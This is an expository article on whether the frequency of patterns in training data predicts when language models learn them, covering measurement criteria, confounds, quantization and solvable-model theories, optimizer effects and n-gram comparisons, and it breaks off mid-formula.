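# Does training-data frequency predict the order in which language models learn?

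## What it means for frequency to predict the order of learning

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. It learns common words and stock phrases early in training, before rare facts, long-distance grammar and arithmetic, which it learns later or not at all. Small models also finish training without some of the abilities that larger models learn from the same text. A common explanation for both observations is that models learn patterns in order of frequency, starting with those that occur most often in the training text.

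Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that the statistics of the training data strongly constrain the order in which capabilities appear. Their leading example is word learning, where a word's frequency in the training text is the main predictor of when a model learns it. But frequency could predict the order of learning without causing it. Whether it is a cause depends on what else varies with it. The answer also depends on two earlier choices, namely what to count and when to say that a model has learned something.

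### Training, surprisal and checkpoints

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the token that actually follows slightly more probable. Each adjustment, made on a batch of text, is called a training step.

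The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 1/8 after "the cat sat on the", the surprisal of "mat" is 3 bits; at a probability of 1/2, it would be 1 bit. (Training programs mostly use the natural logarithm, which changes only the unit.) Training reduces the loss, which is the average surprisal over many tokens. Because the loss is an average, it can fall smoothly while the surprisal of single tokens drops at very different times. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern by following individual tokens through training.

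To see such differences, researchers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. They can then give each checkpoint the same test on text that the model never trained on. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained networks of three designs, six times each from different random starting points, and saved 73 checkpoints per run, 1,314 in all.

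An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens. An n-gram model is a crude predictor that uses counts of these sequences to predict the next token from the previous n−1, and n is called its order. The unigram model (n = 1) ignores the context and gives each token a probability equal to its share of the text. A trigram model (n = 3) gives "hand" a high probability after "the other" because "the other hand" is a common trigram.

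Under Zipf's law, the frequency of the k-th most common item in a text is roughly proportional to 1/k. The thousandth most common word, for example, appears about a thousandth as often as the most common one. Frequencies in text therefore span a very wide range, and most distinct patterns are rare. If frequency determines when a model learns each pattern, learning times should also vary widely.

### Two forms of the claim

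Within one training run, the claim means that a model learns more frequent patterns earlier. Across models of different sizes, it means that small models master the frequent patterns and only larger ones also master the rare ones. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) connect the two in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that prediction breaks down into discrete skills, which they call quanta, that the frequencies with which text requires these skills follow a Zipf-like power law, and that networks learn the most used skills first. If so, a short run ends before the network learns the rarer skills, and a small network lacks the capacity to learn them.

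The order in which patterns appear during training can still differ from the order in which they appear as models get larger. A model might need many examples to learn a pattern but very few parameters to store it. The pattern would then come late in every run, yet small models would master it if they trained for long enough. The smallest model that masters a pattern is also defined only for a fixed amount of training. To compare sizes, Wang and colleagues trained each of 60 models, from roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. Some of the small models might have mastered the pattern with more tokens.

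### What to count

The sentence "Kabul is the capital of Afghanistan" is an occurrence of the token "Kabul", the bigram "capital of", the pair Kabul and Afghanistan, the construction "X is the Y of Z", and perhaps the skill of recalling capitals. "Capital of" is common, the pair is much rarer, and nobody knows offhand how often text requires recalling a capital. The claim that frequent things are learned first can therefore hold for some of these units but not others.

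Tokens are the easiest to count. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, took 611 words from a checklist that researchers use for children's vocabulary and computed the logarithm of each word's occurrences per thousand tokens of training text. N-grams are nearly as easy to count, and Michaelov, Levy and Bergen treat a word's own frequency and its n-gram probability as separate predictors. A count can cover the whole corpus or only the text the model has seen so far. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026), which studies how models learn to compare two entities, uses a running count of how many times each entity has occurred up to the training step under test. A rare name that first appears late in training has a running count of zero until then, whatever its frequency in the whole corpus.

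For facts, how often a single name appears is often the wrong thing to count. "Afghanistan" appears in many news stories that never mention the country's currency, so a model could see the name thousands of times but have few chances to learn what the currency is. Counting the passages that mention both entities is a better measure, but it is still a proxy, because a passage can contain two names without stating how they are related.

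Constructions have no fixed wording to search for, so someone has to annotate the grammar before they can be counted. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) compares embedded questions ("I know what she wanted") with pseudo-clefts ("What she wanted was a rest") and finds that models learn the more frequent construction earlier in training. The frequency ratio, about 15 to 1, comes from an annotated collection of English text, not from the models' own training corpus. A difference that large probably holds in the training corpus too, though a ratio of 1.5 to 1 might not.

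Uses of a skill are hard to count in training text. One could count uses of addition by searching for sums such as "2534 + 7261 =", but most text does not indicate which skill a model needs to continue it. Michaud and colleagues looked at how the loss on single tokens changes with model size. If predicting a token depended on only one skill, its loss should drop once, at the size where models acquire that skill. They found some tokens like this, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes, which suggests that predicting them takes several skills. Each occurrence of such a token would then count towards several skills, in unknown proportions.

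It is also unclear where one skill ends and the next begins. Michaud and colleagues group tokens into candidate skills using a trained model's gradients (the adjustments that each token would cause in training). Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) object in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* that skills found after the fact in this way often do not correspond to anything a person would recognise. The method also risks circularity, because a count derived from a trained model is not independent of what that model has learned, which makes it a poor test of whether frequency came first.

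### Dating the moment of learning

A pattern's acquisition time is the training step or token count at which a model first meets a stated criterion for having learned it. Researchers use three main criteria.

One is the midpoint of a fitted curve. Wang and colleagues describe the loss on a token as a plateau, a drop and a second plateau:

loss(t) ≈ final loss + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))], where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

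Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1; λ sets how abrupt the drop is; and τ, the centre of the drop, is the learning time. The variable t can be the training step, the amount of data or the size of the model, so the same formula applies to both forms of the claim.

The other two are thresholds, which Liu and colleagues define for accuracy on small tasks. Under an absolute threshold, a model learns a task at the first checkpoint where its accuracy exceeds a fixed level, such as 80 percent. Under a relative threshold, it learns the task at the first checkpoint where its accuracy reaches a fixed fraction of its best accuracy on that task.

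An invented case shows how far these can diverge. Suppose that a model's accuracy at forming plurals starts at 10 percent, ends at 70 percent, and rises along a sigmoid with its centre at 40 billion tokens:

accuracy(t) = 10 + 60 × σ((t − 40)/10), with t in billions of tokens

Under the midpoint criterion, the model learns the plural at 40 billion tokens. Accuracy passes 50 percent at about 47 billion tokens and reaches 56 percent, which is 80 percent of its best value, at about 52 billion. It never reaches 80 percent, so under that absolute threshold the model never learns the plural. Suppose the model also learns the past tense, with accuracy that starts at 10 percent, ends at 100 percent, and follows a curve of the same steepness with its midpoint at 45 billion tokens.

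| Criterion | Plural (ends at 70%) | Past tense (ends at 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of the sigmoid | 40 billion | 45 billion |
| Absolute threshold, 50% | 47 billion | 43 billion |
| Absolute threshold, 80% | never | 58 billion |
| Relative threshold, 80% of best | 52 billion | 58 billion |

The plural comes first by the midpoint and the relative threshold, but the past tense comes first by either absolute threshold. If plurals were more frequent, the same run would support the frequency claim under the first two criteria and contradict it under the absolute thresholds. The choice of criterion matters in practice too. Liu and colleagues find that models agree on the order of learning much less under relative thresholds than under absolute ones.

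They prefer absolute thresholds because a weak model can reach most of its own best accuracy while hardly being able to do the task. That seems right if the aim is to measure when an ability becomes usable. But when a model reaches an absolute threshold depends on both how fast it learns and the accuracy at which it stops improving, and frequency might affect the two differently.

Chang and Bergen average a word's surprisal over up to 512 held-out occurrences at each of about 200 points in training, then fit a sigmoid to the averages. They count the word as learned at the step where the fitted curve crosses a cutoff halfway between the surprisal of random guessing and the lowest surprisal the model reaches for that word. For "for", in one of their models, random guessing gives 14.9 bits (a choice among some 30,000 tokens) and the lowest value is 4.4 bits, so the cutoff is 9.65 bits. The sigmoid's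 own midpoint would have been a poor criterion here, because the model learned "for" so early that the data covered only the tail of the sigmoid. The fitted curve had an upper plateau of more than 150,000 bits, and its midpoint fell at 10^−9.6 steps, before the first step of training.

Smaller decisions also affect the measured order. If the invented model above had a checkpoint every 20 billion tokens, both skills would cross 50 percent between the checkpoints at 40 and 60 billion, and they would tie. Accuracy also fluctuates, so one unusually high score can make a skill seem to be learned too early. Liu and colleagues try a stricter variant that requires three successive checkpoints above the threshold. Tasks that a model never learns also need a position in the order, and Liu and colleagues put them all together at the end.

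### Rank correlation and what it leaves open

Once every pattern has a frequency and a date, the usual summary is a rank correlation. Spearman's coefficient compares two rankings of the same n items. With no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an item's two ranks. It equals 1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and lies near 0 when they are unrelated.

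Take five skills, numbered 1 to 5 from the most to the least frequent, and suppose that a model learns them in the order 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. Skill 3 is third by frequency and fourth by acquisition, and skill 4 is fourth by frequency and third by acquisition. The other three match. The squared differences add up to 2, and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders of five skills, five agree with the frequency ranking at least this well, so a random order would do so about 4 percent of the time. (Studies that correlate frequency itself with acquisition time, instead of two rankings, report the same relation with a minus sign: higher frequency, earlier date.)

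Suppose the more frequent skills are also easier, so that ranking the skills from easiest to hardest also gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The correlation between ease and acquisition order is then also 0.9. If skill 4 were slightly easier than skill 3, ease would match the acquisition order perfectly, and the correlation between frequency and acquisition order would still be 0.9.

Two different processes could produce that number. In one, every skill needs about the same number of examples, and the model sees enough examples of the common skills sooner. In the other, all five skills have plenty of examples, but the hard ones take more training steps to learn. Both can produce the same order, but if the frequency of skill 5 doubled and nothing else changed, the model would learn it sooner in the first process and at the same point as before in the second.

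An effect of frequency is the change in acquisition time that results from changing frequency while everything else stays fixed. A correlation describes only how frequency and acquisition time are related across the patterns in a given corpus. That may be enough for forecasting, as long as frequent patterns remain the easy ones, but it doesn't show that adding text will make a model learn an ability sooner. Even an effect on acquisition time need not change the order, since skill 5 could be learned much sooner and still come last.

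Such alignments are common in real text. Among the words that Chang and Bergen studied, frequent words tend to be shorter (a correlation of −0.49 between log frequency and length) and less concrete (−0.64). A regression can adjust for variables like these, but only if researchers have measured them.

### Difficulty, prerequisites and redundancy

Three confounds (variables that travel with frequency and could produce the same order of learning) matter most for language models.

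Difficulty is the amount of training a pattern needs at a fixed frequency. Predicting "Kong" after "Hong" requires only the previous token. Predicting "are" in "The keys to the cabinet in the hall are" requires a noun several words back, with two other nouns in between. Even if such sentences were as common as "Hong Kong", the second pattern would probably take longer to learn. Wang and colleagues measured, for each token, how much preceding context a model needs to reach 90 percent of its full predictive performance. Models learn tokens earlier if they need little context, and also if they are frequent. The paper plots these two trends separately, so the plots cannot show how much of each trend is due to the other.

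Some of this overlap is unavoidable. A long n-gram can never be more frequent than the shorter n-grams inside it, because every "on the other hand" is also an occurrence of "the other". This bears on the distributional simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to fit low-order statistics of their data, such as single-token frequencies, before higher-order ones. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which argues for the study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that the real bias is towards patterns that occur disproportionately often, which tend to be simple. So just as simplicity can confound the effect of frequency, the apparent effect of simplicity may be due to frequency.

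A prerequisite is a skill that a model must learn, or that greatly helps if learned, before another skill. To turn "run" into "RUNNING" one has to form "running" and put it in capitals. Liu and colleagues built 38 tasks by chaining simpler ones like this, and their hypothesis is that a model acquires each component no later than the combination. They are careful to say that the dependencies are part of the design of the tasks, and that a model may in fact take some other route. Wang and colleagues put the general idea in a formula, in which the learning time of a token is roughly the latest of the learning times of all the regularities needed to predict it:

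τ(token) ≈ max τ(regularity)

Under this formula, a very frequent token can be learned late because it depends on one rare or difficult regularity. But prerequisites and frequency usually predict the same order. If every use of a combined skill is also a use of its components, the components are at least as frequent as the combination, so prerequisites and frequency both predict that the components are learned first.

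Redundancy is support for a pattern from text other than its own distinct occurrences. It includes exact copies and indirect evidence, which is text that helps a model learn a construction without containing it. A cookie notice that appears word for word on a thousand websites adds a thousand to the count of every phrase in it, but a model may learn much less from the thousandth copy than from a new sentence. Copies therefore make a raw count too high as a measure of evidence. "Two ocelots were" is a rare string, but every sentence with "two dogs were" or "three cars were" helps teach the same agreement. A raw count of the rare string is too low because it leaves out this indirect evidence. Frequent constructions may also have more related constructions, in which case part of the apparent benefit of their frequency comes from those related constructions.

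### What observation, synthetic data and corpus edits can establish

Most studies are observational. Researchers count how often each pattern appears in a model's ordinary training text, record when the model learns it, and correlate the two. This can show whether frequency predicts the order of learning, and how well, in the kind of text that matters in practice. It can also refute the claim that frequency alone determines the order, if a frequent pattern is learned after rarer ones. But the correlation by itself cannot show that frequency affects when a pattern is learned.

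Synthetic experiments replace natural text with data whose properties the experimenter sets. Wang and colleagues note that one can measure learning times in a natural corpus after the fact, but it is hard to change the corpus's distribution while keeping everything else the same. Michaud and colleagues built 500 equally difficult subtasks, in each of which the network must say whether the number of ones among three particular bits is odd or even. They made some subtasks far more common than others to isolate the effect of frequency. Wang and colleagues instead varied difficulty, using arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths and making every length equally common. Experiments like these can show that frequency or difficulty is able to determine the order of learning. They cannot show how much each matters in English, because nobody knows whether natural text divides into such neat,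 independent pieces.

Corpus edits lie between the two. The experimenter removes, adds or repeats some text in a natural corpus, trains a new model and compares it with one trained on the original. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* varied the share of synthetic examples of the comparison task mixed into natural text, using 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent. At every share, the models went through a phase in which their answers followed the frequencies of the entities, but they learned the correct method of comparison only when the share exceeded a critical level. A correlation across patterns in a single corpus could not have isolated the effect of that share.

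Barez and colleagues regard this sort of controlled manipulation as the strongest evidence, but say its expense has kept it rare at realistic scales. They name one notable exception, a set of three models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens with different filtering. That result concerned which knowledge can be kept out of a model, not when a model learns it. Edits to training data also seldom change only what was intended. Deleting every sentence that contains a construction also removes the other words in those sentences and any indirect evidence they gave for something else, and the replacement text may add evidence of its own.

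## Theoretical models in which frequent skills are learned first

Michaud and colleagues proposed the quantization model, the best-known theory in which networks learn frequent skills first, to explain how a language model's average loss can fall smoothly with more parameters or training text while particular abilities often appear abruptly. The smooth decline follows a power law, meaning that the reducible part of the loss is proportional to a fixed negative power of the model's size or of the amount of data. In this theory, the smooth curve is an average over many small, sudden improvements, one for each skill, and its shape depends on how often predicting text requires each skill.

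### The quantization model

The model's three hypotheses, in brief, are that a network either has a skill or lacks it, that a well-trained network learns skills in order of usefulness, and that their frequencies of use follow a power law. If k is a skill's place in that order, the probability that a randomly chosen example needs it is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

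The hypothesis is that networks learn the most useful skills first. This order matches the order of frequency under the further assumption that every use of every skill lowers the loss by the same amount. If learning a skill lowers the loss from b to a on the examples that need it, then learning skill k lowers the average loss by (b − a)p_k, where p_k is the fraction of examples that need skill k. The most frequent skill is therefore also the most useful. Michaud and colleagues also try a case where rarer skills lower the loss more per use, from −log p_k to zero. The total benefit is then p_k × log(1/p_k), which still shrinks as skills get rarer, at least for skills that fewer than 37 percent of examples need. The order therefore stays the same, and the power law still holds apart from a logarithmic correction.

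A network that has learned the first n skills has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of examples that need a skill the network lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which equals n^−α/α, gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

The loss above the floor a is therefore proportional to n^−α. The remaining step is to work out how many skills a network can learn for a given size or amount of data.

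The prediction for network size is based on the assumption that each skill takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/C skills, so its excess loss is proportional to (N/C)^−α, and hence to N^−α.

For data, the assumption is that a network needs at least m examples of a skill to learn it, with the same m for every skill. A training set of D examples contains about Dp_k examples of skill k. The rarest skill that the network can learn is therefore the one for which Dp_n = m. Since p_n is proportional to n^−(α+1), solving for n gives

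n ∝ (D/m)^(1/(α+1))

Putting this into n^−α makes the excess loss proportional to D^−α/(α+1).

With α = 0.4, a tenfold increase in size lets a network learn ten times as many skills and cuts the excess loss to about 40 percent of its original value. A tenfold increase in data lets it learn only about 5.2 times as many, because each further skill is rarer and takes more text to reach the threshold, and the excess loss falls to 52 percent.

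The argument about data explains why frequent skills are learned first. If every skill requires the same number of examples, m, frequent skills reach m sooner. The argument about size doesn't explain why a small network would learn the frequent skills, because a network with room for 100 skills could in principle store any 100. The theory assumes that it stores the 100 most useful. The theory therefore gives less support to the claim that small models learn only the frequent skills than to the claim about order within a training run.

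The power law is weak evidence that networks learn skills one by one, or that they learn them in order of frequency, because other theories derive power laws without any discrete skills. Michaud and colleagues found that loss fell as N^−0.083 across six sizes of Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same text. If their theory holds, skill frequencies in that text must fall as k^−1.083, which is close to Zipf's law. The researchers tried to measure these frequencies by clustering tokens with similar gradients, and got an exponent of −1.24 with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

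### The multitask sparse parity experiment

Michaud and colleagues designed their 500 odd-or-even subtasks to check that the mechanism can work. Each input is a string of 600 bits. Only one of the first 500 bits is a 1, and its position indicates which subtask to perform. The other 100 bits are random, and each subtask has its own three positions among them. For example, if a subtask's positions are 2, 7 and 30 and the bits there are 1, 0 and 1, the answer is even because two of the bits are ones.

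The input doesn't show which three positions matter, so the network has to learn them from examples. Knowing only two of the three bits leaves the answer at fifty-fifty, which makes each subtask a good stand-in for a skill that a network either has or lacks.

The frequency of the k-th most common subtask was proportional to k^−1.4 (α = 0.4), so the most common subtask was about 6,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Each batch of 20,000 examples contained roughly 6,900 examples of the most common subtask and about one of the rarest. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 units.

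The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. These drops came at different times, and the average loss over all subtasks fell smoothly. With more data or more hidden units, networks learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The number learned grew with the amount of data at about the predicted rate. The results for network size were noisier, possibly because a network's random initial weights influence which subtasks it learns.

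Because the subtasks are all equally difficult and unrelated to each other, this is good evidence that frequency alone can produce an order of learning. The learning times fit the theory less well. For training in which the network sees each example only once, Michaud and colleagues had assumed that the number of steps needed to learn a skill with frequency p is proportional to 1/p, reasoning that rare skills contribute proportionally smaller gradients. They counted a subtask as learned once its loss fell below 0.1 bits, and found that the number of steps was proportional to p^−0.81. A subtask ten times rarer therefore took about 6.5 times as long to learn, rather than the predicted ten times.

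### Why gradient descent takes time proportional to 1/frequency

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, derive the 1/p relation for a simplified network trained on the same kind of parity problem. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, averaged over the examples. A skill that 1 percent of examples use therefore contributes only 1 percent as much to that average as it would if every example used it.

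In the simplified network, two parameters, a and b, control each skill, and their product R = ab is the strength with which the network applies it. The correct strength is S. On examples that use the skill, the loss is (S − R)²/2, and such examples make up a share p of the data. With learning rate η, gradient descent changes the parameters at the rates

da/dt = ηpb(S − R)
db/dt = ηpa(S − R)

If a and b start out equal, they stay equal, and the strength changes at the rate

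dR/dt = 2ηpR(S − R)

The factor p is the frequency of the skill. The factor S − R is the remaining error, which slows learning down near the end. The factor R makes the start slow, because each parameter's gradient is proportional to the other parameter, and both are small at first. Together they produce a sigmoid:

R(t) = S / (1 + (S/R0 − 1) × e^(−2ηpSt))

where R0 is the strength at the start of training. The strength reaches half its target when the term after the 1 in the denominator equals 1, which happens at

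t = ln(S/R0 − 1) / (2ηpS)

Nam and colleagues assume that all skills have the same S and R0, so only p differs and acquisition time is exactly proportional to 1/p. The equation still holds when targets differ. Nam and colleagues also describe an earlier analysis of linear networks by Andrew Saxe and colleagues, in which the components of a task have different strengths and the network learns the stronger ones first.

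Suppose skill A appears in 1 percent of examples and has a target of 0.1, while skill B appears in 0.2 percent and has a target of 1. Both start at R0 = 0.001. The logarithm is ln 99 ≈ 4.6 for A and ln 999 ≈ 6.9 for B, and pS is 0.001 for A and 0.002 for B. The first two rows of the table give the midpoints for A and B, and the other two give the midpoints when one property of A is changed at a time.

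| Skill | Frequency p | Target S | Midpoint, in units of 1/(2η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.1 | 4,600 |
| B | 0.002 | 1 | 3,450 |
| A with B's target | 0.01 | 1 | 690 |
| A at three times its frequency | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1,530 |

The network learns B first, although B is five times rarer than A. If the targets were equal, it would learn A first, and the learning times would differ by exactly the ratio of the frequencies (690 against 3,450). So in this theory, the order of learning follows frequency only when all else is equal.

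Usefulness, which the quantization model ranked skills by, doesn't determine the order either. Learning a skill from scratch lowers the average loss by about pS²/2, which is 0.00005 for A and 0.001 for B, so B is the more useful of the two. But if A were three times as frequent, it would be learned well before B while still lowering the average loss by only about a seventh as much. This is because, apart from the logarithm, speed depends on p × S, while usefulness depends on p × S².

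Unlike the simplified network, real networks must first discover what each skill is. Nam and colleagues account for this with a single constant, which they fitted to a network learning one parity subtask. Learning took 22 times as long as in the simplified network. With the same constant, they predicted when a network trained by gradient descent would learn each of five subtasks with frequencies proportional to k^−1.6. The subtasks emerged at about the predicted times, though the network took longer than predicted to finish learning each one. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, also learned five subtasks at times proportional to 1/p, where a subtask counted as learned once it reached 5 percent of the target strength.

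One constant was enough because the subtasks were equally difficult. In this theory, multiplying a skill's difficulty by some factor delays learning as much as dividing its frequency by the same factor. For example, a skill with a slow-down factor of 220 would take as long to learn as a skill with a factor of 22 that was ten times rarer.

The same experiments support the idea of a data threshold, about 800 examples per subtask for these networks. They also show why frequency predicts learning order less reliably across network sizes. Each subtask needed about four hidden units, and in some runs a small network used its units on a rarer subtask and left a more frequent one unlearned.

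### How Adam changes the dependence on frequency

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, in which a parameter with a gradient a thousand times smaller moves a thousand times less. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer (a rule for turning gradients into parameter changes) that divides each parameter's update by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If the gradients are small only because the skill is rare, this division cancels much of the difference in how far parameters move. Theorists often study a simpler substitute for Adam called sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount.

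For this reason, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Physics of Skill Learning* that acquisition time should be proportional to 1/p only under plain gradient descent. They simulated two skills, each with its own direction in a space of 1,000 parameters, and made the second skill rarer and rarer. Under gradient descent, the ratio of the second skill's acquisition time to the first's grew in proportion to the frequency ratio. Under sign descent, it levelled off at 2. Adam's results fell in between. When they trained an actual network with Adam on two parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other, the rarer task took only about twice as long to learn.

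The figure of 2 arises because the skills compete. Each parameter's gradient is the sum of the skills' contributions, and the common skill's contribution is nearly always larger, so it determines the sign. The rare skill makes hardly any progress until the network has learned the common one, whose gradient then vanishes. The rare skill's contribution then determines the signs, and learning it takes as long as learning the first skill did. Frequency therefore determines the order of learning but has almost no effect on the timing, since a skill a hundred times rarer and one a thousand times rarer are both learned in about twice the first skill's time. In the limiting case of many skills with widely separated frequencies, which the paper calls the Domino model, the time to learn a skill is proportional to its frequency rank.

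Even the order depends on how the skills share parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* includes a smaller demonstration with four losses, weighted 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Sign descent reduced all four at the same pace when each loss depended on its own parameter, but one after another, in descending order of weight, when every parameter affected all four losses. Gradient descent reduced them in that order in both arrangements. Nobody knows which arrangement is closer to how language models store skills, and there may well be some of each.

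This helps to explain the exponent of 0.81 in the sparse parity experiment, since Michaud and colleagues trained their networks with Adam. *Physics of Skill Learning* reports a rerun of that experiment with four settings of Adam. In the best-performing settings, loss tended to fall with training steps at a rate between two predictions, one assuming learning times proportional to 1/p and the other assuming learning times proportional to rank.

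Published results on language models point the same way, but uncertainly. The quantization model requires loss to fall more slowly with data than with model size, since the exponent is α/(α+1) for data and α for size. DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling study fits this, with exponents of 0.28 for data and 0.34 for size. A later reanalysis of the same results gave 0.37 for data and 0.34 for size, but the quantization model would predict about 0.25 for data.

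Tokens allow a more direct comparison of the optimizers, because their frequencies are easy to count. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, begin with a deliberately simple case in which each token k, with frequency π_k, has a single parameter of its own. Under gradient descent, the error in that parameter after t steps is

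error(t) = (1 − ηπ_k)^t × error(0)

Raising the learning rate η cannot eliminate the delay in learning rare tokens, because training becomes unstable on the most frequent token when η exceeds about 1/π_1. At that limit, the most frequent token's error disappears in one step, while a token a thousand times rarer loses 0.1 percent of its error per step and needs about 690 steps to halve it. Under sign descent, all the errors shrink at the same pace regardless of token frequency.

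Kunstner and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple classifier with the loss function that language models use. Under gradient descent, in the limit of very small steps, the loss on token k falls in proportion to 1/(π_k t), where π_k is the token's frequency and t is training time. A token that is a thousand times rarer therefore takes about a thousand times as long to reach the same low loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls as e^(−ct), where c is the same for every token. They acknowledge that this setting favours sign descent because each token has its own input.

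They also trained OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 Small on a collection of Wikipedia articles and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about a tenth of the text. Gradient descent made little or no progress on the groups of rare tokens, while Adam made progress on every group. To test whether the imbalance in token frequency was the cause, they added about 10,000 new classes of five images each to a dataset of handwritten digits, which originally had ten classes of about 5,000 images each. The two optimizers had done equally well on the original dataset. On the altered one, gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half the data, while Adam learned both the rare and the common classes.

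Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, apply this result to token frequencies that follow Zipf's law. Their model predicts the next token from the current one alone, using a table with a weight for every pair of tokens. Under gradient descent, the error in the weights for a current token i shrinks by the same formula as above, at a rate set by that token's frequency, so the model learns what follows common tokens first. After t steps, it has learned what follows roughly the t most common tokens and has made little progress on the rest. In a vocabulary of 10,000, the 100 most common tokens account for about half of all text. Learning what follows these tokens removes about half of the excess loss, and removing most of the other half takes nearly a hundred times as many steps.

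To cut the excess loss to a fraction ε of its starting value, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows with vocabulary size d as d^(1−ε), while for sign descent the number grows as d^(1/2). If the vocabulary becomes a hundred times larger and ε is 0.1, gradient descent needs about 63 times as many steps and sign descent 10 times as many. The predictions matched the behaviour of the same simple model on pairs of tokens from OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages.

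Sign descent still learns some weights before others in this model, but the order depends on each weight's correct value rather than on how often the first token occurs. The correct weight for a pair is the share of the first token's occurrences that are followed by the second. Each weight starts at zero and moves by the same amount at every step, so the time it needs is proportional to that share, and weak associations reach their targets sooner than strong ones. If "Kong" follows 90 percent of the occurrences of "Hong", the weight for the pair takes as long to learn as any other weight of 0.9, however often "Hong" occurs.

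These results weaken the expectation that, for language models trained with Adam, acquisition time is proportional to 1/frequency, at least among patterns common enough to appear in nearly every batch. They don't rule out an effect of frequency, because the theoretical results for sign descent assume that the optimizer uses the whole dataset at every step, so even the rarest token contributes to every gradient. Kunstner and colleagues show that gradient descent learns rare tokens slowly even in that setting, but they leave open how rarity interacts with small batches.

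When a model trains on batches, how fast it learns a skill also depends on how often examples appear. If a skill occurs once in a billion tokens and takes 800 examples to learn, any optimizer will need about 800 billion tokens to learn it in a single pass. A 1/p relation can therefore come either from small gradients, which Adam largely corrects, or from a shortage of examples, which it cannot correct. With Adam, frequency should matter most for patterns that are rare relative to the length of training.

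### Assumptions that evidence from language has to test

Frequency has a clear effect in all of these models because so much else is equal. In the quantization model, every skill needs the same number of parameters and examples. In the solvable model, every skill has the same target, starting strength and slow-down factor. Unequal difficulty would disturb the order more the more widely it varied compared with frequency. If the frequency p of the kth most common skill falls as k^−1.4 and acquisition time is proportional to 1/p, a skill ten times as hard as the others drops from 20th place to about 100th. Random differences of that size would scramble the order among skills of similar frequency, but the most common skills would still be learned long before skills thousands of times rarer.

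The models also treat skills as independent. Each parity input involves exactly one subtask, and no subtask depends on another. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a hierarchy might be more realistic, and in a hierarchy a network may have to learn a rarer skill before a frequent one that depends on it. They think it is probably even riskier to assume that everything a network learns is discrete. If a skill improves gradually, frequency can't predict when it is learned, because that doesn't happen at a single moment.

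Finally, in the quantization model and the solvable model only a skill's own examples contribute to learning it. *Physics of Skill Learning* includes a variant without this restriction, in which the push towards skill i is proportional to

Σ_k C_ik p_k u_k

Here C_ik is the overlap between the directions in which skills i and k move the parameters (1 for a skill with itself), and u_k is the part of skill k that the network has yet to learn, which is 1 at the start. In simulations with more skills than parameters, negative overlaps made some skills worse than they had been before training. Positive overlaps let a common skill help a rare one. For example, if a rare skill has a frequency of 0.001 and an overlap of 0.1 with a common skill whose frequency is 0.1, then at the start of training the rare skill's own examples contribute 0.001 to the push and the common skill's examples contribute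 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The rare skill's own frequency therefore accounts for only one eleventh of the initial push.

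## Tracking n-gram statistics during training

Theories of skill learning start from a list of skills with known frequencies, which natural text doesn't provide, but researchers can count the n-grams in a text. An n-gram model also makes a prediction at every position, so researchers can compare its predictions with those of a language model at each checkpoint. Language models come to resemble the unigram model first, then the bigram model, then higher-order models. This order could reflect frequency, since single tokens are more frequent than pairs and pairs more frequent than triples, but a bigram also involves less context than a trigram, probably takes less to represent, and may reduce the loss more.

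### Measuring the distance to an n-gram model

The probability that an n-gram model gives to a token is a ratio of two counts:

p(token | context) = count(context followed by token) / count(context)

An n-gram model predicts each token from the previous n−1 tokens. If "on the other" occurs 1,000 times in a corpus and "hand" follows it 400 times, the 4-gram model gives "hand" a probability of 0.4 after that phrase. Most long sequences occur once or never, and such small counts make poor estimates, so the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the practical limit at n = 4 or 5.

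One way to compare the two models is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the n-gram model's distribution over the next token and p is the language model's, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(w) × log₂(q(w)/p(w))

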